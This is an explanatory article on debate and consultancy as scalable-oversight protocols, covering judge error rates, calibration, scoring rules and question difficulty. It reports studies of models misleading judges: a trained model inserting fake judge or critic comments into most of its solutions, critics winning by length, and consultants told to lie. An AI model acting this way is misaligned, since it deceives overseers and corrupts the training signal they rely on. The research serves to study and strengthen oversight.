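# Debate and consultancy as oversight protocols: judge error rates and task difficulty

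## What debate and consultancy are

Debate and consultancy are methods from scalable oversight, the study of how a less capable supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. In a consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. Researchers test both methods on questions with known answers so they can measure how often the judge is wrong. Consultancy usually serves as the baseline for evaluating debate.

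Developers need such methods because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its outputs score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model. Both methods train the model to produce whatever the rater approves of, which works as long as approval tracks quality. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, order tasks by how closely the two match. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They can't manually control a robot through a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the rater to spot. The ratings then no longer separate true answers from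 false ones, and the model learns to give answers that sound right whether or not they are.

### One picture, two procedures

A small game from the same paper shows what an opponent adds. A judge who can't see a photograph must decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. The experts (debaters or consultants) can see the photograph, and each may reveal one pixel of it to the judge per game. They can't fake the pixel, but anything else they say may be false.

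Suppose the photograph shows a cat. In the debate both experts see it, but the judge sees only their statements and any rectangles they draw on a blank background. The cat's advocate draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The dog's advocate can't concede the eye, so it says the green is a blade of grass and the dog is playing on a lawn. The cat's advocate replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. The dog's advocate now needs an explanation that fits its earlier one. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single point, the cat's advocate reveals its one pixel there, and the judge can see who was lying. The pixel is useful mainly as a threat, because each expert can use it to expose a colour the other has misstated. An expert who doesn't reveal its pixel has in effect agreed with the other's claims about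 colour.

Irving and colleagues describe only the debate, but a consultancy on the same photograph is easy to construct. One expert, the consultant, sees the picture and must argue for an animal chosen by coin toss. The judge knows this, so the consultant's side is no clue to what the picture shows. Suppose the picture shows a cat but the coin lands on dog. The consultant says that the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and as evidence it reveals a green pixel, which is really the cat's eye. The judge asks whether the green continues above and below that point, and the consultant falsely says yes. The judge can also ask about ears and whiskers and hope for a contradiction, but nobody else in the session has seen the picture. If the coin had landed on cat, the session would have sounded much the same, except that the consultant would have called the green pixel an eye instead of grass.

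### The claim that lies are harder than refutations

In the general version of the game, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a system that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honesty wins, because a lie gives the opponent a winning reply. After training, the developer can ask the system questions without running a debate.

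Their best intuition for this comes from the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is any good. But if an equally strong player tries to punish the move and they play on to the end, the novice can count the score. (They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, in which perfect play lets a limited judge settle far harder questions than it could check alone.)

In debate as intended, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one debater a wrong answer to defend, because if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy.

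Whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical matter, as Irving and colleagues say themselves, and they spend a good part of the paper on ways it could fail:

- The lie may be something the judge already believes, so that a sound refutation makes no impression.
- The judge may not be able to follow the refutation. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters can narrow things down to one inference, but that inference may still hide a flaw behind terms the judge has never met.
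- The truth may depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence together, while a debate follows a single line of argument.
- The judge may never settle. In their holiday example one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. Then it turns out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and then that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a decent reason to side with whoever spoke last. If that is still going on when the debate hits its limit, the verdict says little about the question.

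The evidence on the first of these worries is mixed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 119 of 188 human judges sided with the debater whose case used a cognitive bias. Only two of a further eight judges, who decided by looking for inconsistencies, did the same, but eight people are too few to show that this approach protects against bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and nearly six in ten chose the wrong answer before reading a debate, compared with a little over four in ten afterwards. So refutation can correct some people who start out wrong, but many of them don't change their minds.

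The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits rather than language. The judge was a small image classifier trained to identify the digit from six of its inked pixels. When the six pixels were picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then added two debaters who could see the whole image. One claimed the true digit, the other committed in advance to a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher, and its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

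Part of that jump comes from the format, because the classifier chose among ten digits when working alone but between only two in the debate. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge could name any digit and every wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy with six pixels was then 74.4%. This is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%, and it is still a real gain. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. The honest player therefore couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. With a slightly different rule about evidence, the honest player might have won those games too.

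### Why the comparison is a lone persuader

The digit experiment compares pixels chosen by two debaters with pixels chosen at random. It doesn't include a single helper, honest or dishonest, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy to make that comparison, in an experiment with human debaters at New York University.

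Consultancy was designed as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one unreliable expert. An RLHF-trained model may learn to mislead people, for example by flattering their opinions, because misleading answers earned good ratings. A consultant misleads half of the time because the experimenters tell it to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also treats consultancy as a simplified model of RLHF, one that tests whether a supervisor can evaluate arguments without a critic's help. Outside training, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

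The coin toss is the least realistic part of consultancy, since no developer would make a model defend a random answer to learn the truth. Consultancy therefore has two versions. In **assigned consultancy**, the experimenters tell the expert which answer to defend, usually the wrong one half the time. In **open consultancy**, the expert chooses or produces the answer itself. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that debate researchers should compare against the open version because it is a stronger baseline than the assigned one and simpler than debate. He describes it as a training procedure that closely resembles ordinary RLHF. The expert picks a side and writes a justification, the judge estimates the probability that this side is right, and the expert receives that probability as its reward. A well-trained expert will therefore pick the side it can argue more convincingly. If the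 best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, the expert gives the right answer even if it would rather deceive. If the two cases are equally convincing, a deceptive expert can be wrong every time, whereas an assigned expert would still defend the right answer half the time by chance. Roger responds that anyone who knew they were in that position should toss a coin instead of consulting the AI.

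A researcher who worked on the debate experiments replied to Roger that the 50/50 split was only meant for measurement. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will score 90% without supervising anything, which makes it hard to see what any protocol contributes. That seems right for an experiment on whether judges can resist a lie, but it's a less convincing reason to prefer debate in practice, where the alternative would be a model arguing for its own answer. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline. In its debates, which are also open, one system writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it before the judge rules.

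In AI research, "debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, and the two meanings are regularly confused. In multi-agent debate, several models compare answers over a few rounds and then converge or vote. The aim is a better answer from the group, and there need not be a weaker party to convince. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set that work aside as a technique for self-improvement. Its failures don't show that judged debate fails. In *SLMJury* (2026), for example, small models discussed whether given answers were correct, and no discussion beat its strongest member working alone (the best fell 0.77 percentage points short). That is discouraging evidence about committees of models, but it doesn't test whether a judge who knows less can learn from two experts who know more. Some methods fall between the two kinds of debate.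 *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two stronger models work through their disagreement together instead of competing, but a weaker judge still gives the verdict, so it counts as scalable oversight.

### How a judge's mistakes become training signal

Debate's proponents want to use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, so an error would change the model as well as getting one question wrong. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, whereas rejecting a right answer only leaves a good answer unrewarded.

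In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were about as convinced by consultants who had chosen the wrong answer as by those who had chosen the right one. Training the consultant on those verdicts could reinforce its existing mistakes.

Training can also raise the judge's error rate, because the model gets better at winning approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge model whose weights stayed fixed. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the model faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy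 peaked and then fell. Among other tricks, it learned to write comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its outputs.

Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than without the critic, but lasting reliability matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop training. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, including ones the other player must have solved correctly, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

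## How judge errors are counted

The judge error rate is the share of sessions that end in a wrong verdict. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, so their error rates were 16% and 26%. It takes separate measures to show which mistakes the judges made, how sure they were when they made them, and whether the difference between the formats could be due to chance.

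### Two ways to be wrong

In a consultancy, a judge can endorse a wrong answer that the expert defended (a **false acceptance**) or turn down a right answer that the expert defended (a **false rejection**). The error rate is the sum of the two:

error = P(expert wrong) × P(accept, given wrong) + P(expert right) × P(reject, given right)

In a hypothetical set of 100 consultancies, the expert defends a wrong answer in 50 and a right answer in the other 50, and two judges each evaluate all 100.

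| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 20 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected (of 50) | 6 | 20 |
| Total errors (of 100) | 26 | 26 |

For Judge A the formula gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.26. For Judge B it gives 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.40, which is also 0.26. The total doesn't show that Judge A is gullible and Judge B is suspicious. The totals match only because the expert is wrong in exactly half of the sessions. If the expert were wrong in 20 sessions out of 100, Judge A's error rate would fall to 17.6% and Judge B's would rise to 34.4%.

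In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the same judges showed both patterns of error, depending on the consultant. They accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. Given an overall error rate of 26% and an even split between right and wrong answers, they must have rejected only about 12% of right answers, much like Judge A. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted 13% of its wrong answers and rejected 26% of its right ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily enough for judges to notice, but that judges remained somewhat suspicious of it even when it was honest.

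The split also helps interpret other results. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If the consultants were wrong half the time, most of the extra answers the judges accepted must have been wrong, because accepting five more right answers and five more wrong ones would leave the error rate unchanged.

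Opposite effects on judges can cancel out in debates too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers added rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding to the true side's arguments as often as to the false side's. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had the trick. A plain count of errors would largely miss this shift, because the tricks pushed some judges towards the truth and others away from it.

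### Why false acceptances matter more in training

False acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, because they reward flawed reasoning. A protocol can therefore lower the error rate and still make the training signal worse. Elasky and colleagues' results show this happening. Their judges ruled on solutions to ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) and to competitive programming problems. The percentages below are shares of all sessions, so the two kinds of error add up to the total error rate, apart from rounding.

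| Judge and expert | Format | Total error | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, puzzles | Answer alone | 37.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| | Consultancy | 30.3% | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| | Debate | 19.3% | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | Answer alone | 24.2% | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| | Consultancy | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| | Debate | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
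| Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B, code | Answer alone | 21.7% | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| | Consultancy | 19.5% | 16.0% | 3.5% |
| | Debate | 12.1% | 8.7% | 3.4% |

On the puzzles, letting the expert defend its answer (consultancy) reduced the total error for both judges compared with showing them the answer alone. It nearly eliminated false rejections but increased false acceptances. Consultancy is therefore the better of the two for getting accurate verdicts, but it might not be for training a model on them. Debate did better than consultancy on both counts, although with Opus it still had slightly more false acceptances than the answer alone, a difference of about three puzzles out of 119.

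These shares are the products in the formula above, so they can look reassuringly small even when the judge accepts many of the wrong solutions it sees. The Qwen expert was wrong on only about 26% of the programming problems, so false acceptances in 16.0% of consultancies mean that the judge accepted about six in ten of the wrong solutions. In debate, it accepted about one in three.

False rejections are also a problem. A judge who rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one, but a model can't learn anything from that judge's verdicts. Something close to this happened in the early debate-training runs by Kenton and colleagues, when the critic learned to win on almost every problem.

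### Macro-F1

When most of the expert's answers are right, a judge can get a good error rate by always saying yes. Macro-F1 is a measure that exposes this. It starts with a separate score for each class of answer. For the wrong answers, count the hits (wrong answers the judge rejected), the misses (wrong answers it accepted) and the false alarms (right answers it rejected). Then:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

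The same calculation for right answers gives a second score. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts them all is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 160/180 = 0.89 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. A second judge rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones. It also makes 20 mistakes, so it has the same accuracy. But its F1 is 136/156 = 0.87 for right answers and 24/44 = 0.55 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.71.

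Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because the share of right answers differs between their experts, and because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree. Both are good reasons, and they apply to any experiment in which the expert chooses its own answer. There is less need for macro-F1 when sides are assigned and split evenly between right and wrong answers, because a judge who always says yes is then only 50% accurate.

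A gain in macro-F1 doesn't equal the drop in error rate. For the Qwen judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 in consultancy to 0.833 in debate, while the error rate fell by 7.4 percentage points. Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether a judge makes more false acceptances or false rejections. Judges A and B both have a macro-F1 of 0.73, so researchers still need to report the two kinds of error separately.

### What a judge's confidence adds

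A verdict that a judge gives with 55% confidence and one given with 99% count the same in an error rate. Michael and colleagues asked for more detail. Their judges divided 100% between the two answers after each round, and received a score at the end:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the right answer scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. If the judge instead ends with 90% on the wrong answer, leaving 10% on the right one, the score is −3.32 − 0.10 = −3.42. The penalty for continuing encourages judges to stop when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

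Under logarithmic scoring, judges get the best expected score by stating their actual confidence. If a judge believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88, before any penalty. Stating 95% gives −1.35, because the small gain when the answer is right doesn't make up for the much larger loss when it is wrong.

Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 80% of the time, but their average score was −1.16, worse than the −1 they could have got by answering 50/50 at the start and stopping there. A judge who was right 80% of the time and always stated 80% confidence would have scored −0.72 before the penalty, which probably lowered these judges' average by about 0.2. The rest of the shortfall comes from confidence that didn't match their accuracy. Human debate, at −0.89, was the only one of the four conditions to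 average above −1.

**Calibration** is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), then gives 40 at 65% and gets 28 right (70%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

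For final verdicts, Michael and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. Judges in every condition were overconfident near the top of the confidence scale. Even in human debate, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A low calibration error doesn't prove that a judge is useful, because a judge who always says 50% and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero.

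Confidence ratings can still be useful if all they do is rank verdicts correctly, because a developer can then set aside the doubtful ones. Carro and colleagues tested this with people who judged debates after reading them. The judges rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100, so a rating of 50 didn't mean they expected to be right half of the time. Accuracy was 61.3% over all verdicts and 75.0% over those rated at least 85, but only 27.6% of verdicts were rated that high. Out of 100 verdicts, the developer would keep about 28, of which about 21 would be right, and would need another way to settle the other 72, of which the judges got about 56% right.

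### Comparing formats on the same questions

Some questions are harder than others, so if debate and consultancy use different questions, part of any difference in judge error rates will come from the questions. Using the same questions in both formats prevents this.

Suppose a model judges the same 100 questions in both formats, starting fresh each time, and is wrong on 26 in consultancy and 16 in debate. If it gets 12 questions wrong both times, it gets 14 wrong only in consultancy and 4 wrong only in debate. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only these 18 questions where the outcomes differ. If the formats were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would come up about 3% of the time. With separate sets of 100 questions, the same two error rates would give a figure of about 8%, which most researchers wouldn't treat as evidence of a difference.

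Elasky and colleagues paired their data even more closely by keeping the expert's initial answer the same in every format, so a difference in verdicts couldn't come from the expert having solved the problem better in one of them. They then recalculated the difference in macro-F1 on 10,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much it varied.

People remember what they have read, so they can't judge the same question afresh a second time. Carro and colleagues instead compared each person's answer before and after a single session. Accuracy improved among people who read a debate (McNemar's test, p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among people who took part in a consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is not a detectable change.

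Standard tests assume that sessions are independent, but even with pairing, sessions on the same story share its ambiguities, and sessions with the same judge share that judge's skill. If an unusually good judge takes part in ten sessions, the results reflect that person's skill much more than the protocol. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models, but all concern 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. For their panels of model judges, they treated all the verdicts on one subtopic as a cluster.

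Michael and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale. They had 19 participants, asked several questions about each story to save reading time, and sometimes held several debates on one question. Judges varied a lot in skill, and the two best were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. The consultancies also took place later in the project, with a different mix of people. When Michael and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between judges, the p-value for debate against consultancy rose from 0.04 to 0.0487, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. They found no clear sign that the choice of story determined the outcome.

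### Whether accuracy is the right target

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't rank protocols by judge accuracy. One reason, also raised in the reply to Roger, is that a judge who always agrees with a mostly truthful expert scores well without supervising anything. The paper calls this protocol OpenTrust. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have an error rate below 10%.

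Direct answering, where the judge answers alone, has also been criticized as a baseline because the experts have information or ability that the judge lacks. A protocol may look good just because it passes some of that on to the judge.

Their alternative is the **agent score difference**, which measures how much better an expert does by telling the truth. It requires two runs on each question. In one the expert argues for the true answer, and in the other for the false answer. Each time, the expert's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge ends up giving to the expert's answer:

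agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

If the judge gives a truthful expert a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is 0, which is correct because the protocol gives the expert no reason to be honest.

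The choice of scoring rule can change how two judges compare. Suppose Judges A and B always stated their acceptance rates as probabilities. Judge A would give truthful experts 0.88 and lying ones 0.40, a difference of 0.79 in natural log. Judge B would give 0.60 and 0.12, a difference of 1.61. The logarithmic rule therefore scores Judge B, the more suspicious judge, higher, which suits anyone worried about false acceptances. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a quadratic rule in their experiment to avoid infinite scores. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which gives both judges 0.96.

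The experiment itself was small. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the Claude models sometimes had a calculator. The average agent score differences were:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
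| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than direct answering. Working alone, the judge already gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.81 on these problems, which left little room for any protocol to improve the result. The poor result for consultancy is more surprising, since consultancy differs from the single argument mainly in letting the judge ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be so, but the consultants also had a different prompt, which said it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

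Both the new measure and the old one have the weakness that they rely on a model the experimenters told to lie, which may lie less skilfully than one that learned to deceive in training. Both are also averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single piece of dangerous code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm.

The criticism of accuracy applies most strongly to open formats, where an honest expert can make a useless judge look good. When experts are assigned the right and wrong sides equally often, accuracy reveals such a judge. In a debate where two copies of one model speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever of them is the "agent", so p_false is just 1 − p_true. The agent score difference then depends only on the probability the judge assigns to the right answer, which means it measures much the same thing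 as accuracy. For a person who has to act on an answer, the relevant number is still the chance that it is wrong, whatever incentives the expert had.

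## Choosing questions hard enough to test the method

A protocol can only correct mistakes that judges would otherwise make. If judges get 95 of 100 questions right without it, it can correct at most five. It will probably correct fewer, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, and even a judge who knew everything the experts know would lose marks on those. That judge's error rate is the **error floor**, and the error rate in the comparison condition is the **baseline error**. The difference between them, the **removable error**, is the most any protocol could remove.

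If a protocol removes a fraction r of the removable error, the error rate falls by

visible gain = r × (baseline error − error floor)

Suppose a debate format removes half of the removable error (r = 0.5), and researchers test it on an easy set of questions and a hard set.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 5% | 40% |
| Error floor | 3% | 7.5% |
| Removable error | 2 points | 32.5 points |
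| Error with debate | 4% | 23.75% |
| Visible gain | 1 point | about 16 points |
| Sessions needed per condition | about 6,700 | about 125 |

Debate works equally well in both columns, but on the easy questions hardly anyone could tell. The last row gives the number of sessions needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real gain of this size will come out as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

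n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the easy questions this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01², or about 6,700 sessions in each condition. Small gains take many sessions to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. For comparison, Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions across four conditions between February and August 2023.

Using the same questions in both formats reduces the number needed, but not by enough. Suppose debate corrects 2% of the verdicts on the easy set and turns another 1% from right to wrong, for the same net gain of one percentage point. A paired test would still need about 2,350 questions to detect that gain.

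A study that is too small will usually find no significant difference even if debate works. For the two pairs of models where debate didn't beat consultancy, Elasky and colleagues calculated that almost 1,000 programming problems per pair were enough to reliably detect gains of about 3.3 points of macro-F1 for one pair and 4.6 for the other. They therefore claim only that debate didn't help by more than about three to five points.

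### How much of the removable error debate removed

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were wrong in 26% of consultancies with human experts and 16% of debates. To estimate the error floor set by questionable official answers, the researchers asked debaters after each debate how correct the official answer was. Debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong about 3% of the time. Counting an arguable question as half an error gives a floor of 8% from these rounded percentages, close to the researchers' estimate of about 7.5%. Using their estimate, debate removed 10 of the 18.5 percentage points of avoidable error in consultancy, or about 54%.

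That estimate of the floor may be too high. Michael and colleagues note that participants could sometimes guess the question writer's intended answer even when they disagreed with it. Their review of the mistakes suggests this happened fairly often, since they attributed only 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about 2% of all debates, to a bad question. With a floor of 2%, debate removed 10 of the 24 points of error above the floor, or 42%.

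Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the choice of floor. Detecting a drop from 26% to 16% with 80% power takes about 260 sessions per condition, and the study had only 96 consultancies and 154 debates. The margin of error on the 10-point gain is about 10 points, so although the best single estimate is about half, the true fraction could be close to zero or close to one.

The formula also treats r as fixed, but it probably isn't. If questions get so hard that the honest expert starts making mistakes, a protocol will remove a smaller share of the error even though there is more to remove.

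### Other reasons for a low error rate

When judges rarely err in the comparison condition, the questions may be too easy, the experts may be bad liars, something in the session may give the answer away, or the judge may know nearly as much as the experts. Harder questions won't necessarily fix the last three problems.

Two small pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* ran into all of these problems. The researchers wanted a large gap in expertise, so they recruited five judges who couldn't program. The judges saw a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. Language models argued for the answers, and judges could also search the web. The first pilot used simple questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. The second pilot used much harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, and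 judges were right in nine of ten consultancies and eight of ten debates.

The sample is so small that judges with a true error rate of 26% would get ten out of ten about 5% of the time. Still, the judges' explanations show why they did so well.

Consultants sometimes argued poorly for wrong answers. One question involved a function that counts the sentences beginning with "I", with "Hello world" as the input. The consultant was assigned the wrong answer of 1 and claimed that the text met the condition metaphorically. In the second pilot, a consultant defended its answer by claiming that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer halfway through.

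To check for weak liars, researchers can compare sessions in which the expert was lying with sessions in which it was honest. A competent liar should make the judge less accurate, but in the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant was lying and only 65.6% when it was honest. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies in the experiment by Michael and colleagues also did better against liars. A more direct check is to use better liars on the same questions. When humans replaced GPT-4 as consultants in that experiment, the error rate rose from 20% to 26%, as expected, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

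**Leaked answers.** One question in the first pilot offered the options "(4, 6)" and "[10, 2]". The last line of the code returned a pair of numbers in round brackets, so a judge could pick the right option just by matching the brackets. The way the experts write can also give away the answer. When the researchers gave honest and dishonest models different instructions, the two always differed noticeably in style or formatting, so the pilots used the same prompt for both. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they hid both speeches from the judge until both were ready.

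Researchers can check whether the questions contain cues to the answer by showing judges the question and options without a debate or consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges started with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so the questions contained few useful cues. To check for cues in the arguments, researchers could have another model rewrite both sides in the same style. If judges then make more mistakes although the content hasn't changed, they were relying on style.

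A question doesn't test the method well if the judge can answer it without the expert. One of the non-programmers wrote that they had worked through the computation step by step and solved it themselves. To check for this, researchers can have judges and experts answer the same questions alone. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the expert solved 62.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the judge 12.5%. On the programming problems, the gap was much smaller: their strongest Qwen expert solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%. It's better, though, to give both of them the same finished answers and compare how accurately they sort right from wrong, because a judge who can't produce an answer may still be good at recognising a wrong one.

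The postmortem concludes that the pilots weren't a negative result for debate. It treats the high accuracy in consultancy as a sign that the set-up was invalid, because it lacked the persuasive dishonest models the experiment needed. That seems right, since an experiment can't show that debate protects judges from deception if the judges were never in danger of being deceived.

A high baseline error can also be misleading, because it may come from the judge's instructions rather than the difficulty of the problems. Elasky and colleagues originally told their judge model to be suspicious of a solution's author and to construct its own check of the solution. When they removed those instructions, the smaller Qwen judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score in debate barely moved. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the original gain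 came from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy.

### What easy questions are still good for

Easy questions leave little room for a protocol to reduce judges' errors, but they can still reveal harm. If the baseline error rate is 5%, a protocol can lower it by at most 5 percentage points but could raise it by up to 95. About 430 sessions per condition would be enough to detect a doubling to 10% with 80% power.

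Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate as a judge after consultancy. Its accuracy at choosing between a true and a false statement fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. After debates it fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop wasn't statistically significant. Questions the model already answered fairly accurately could therefore still show that a persuasive expert was talking it out of right answers.

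In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments on coding and reasoning in which the participants came up with their own positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the participants' answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either format. Elasky and Nakasako also found that judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both participants were wrong, and that reading a debate made this worse.

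Before a larger experiment, researchers can run an inexpensive test of whether a protocol makes judges worse at easy questions they can already answer. If it does, the researchers should find out why before paying for hard questions. Passing the test doesn't show that the protocol helps.

### Selecting hard questions

A useful question is one that people usually get wrong without the relevant information and right with it. This makes the baseline error rate high and the lowest achievable error rate low. Michael and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of reading questions tested for both properties.

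To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching. The writers read texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words, many of them science fiction stories, and wrote questions with four possible answers. Two groups of readers then tried each question:

- Five people worked under time pressure. They saw the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then 5 more seconds to choose an answer.
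- Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit and earned a bonus for accuracy. They also said whether the question had a single best answer.

Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of the untimed readers considered it answerable and unambiguous, and if a majority of the writer and those readers agreed on an answer, which became the official one. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. QuALITY-HARD is the half of these (3,360) that most of the hurried readers got wrong. Writers earned bonuses for such questions, which gave them a reason to write hard but fair ones.

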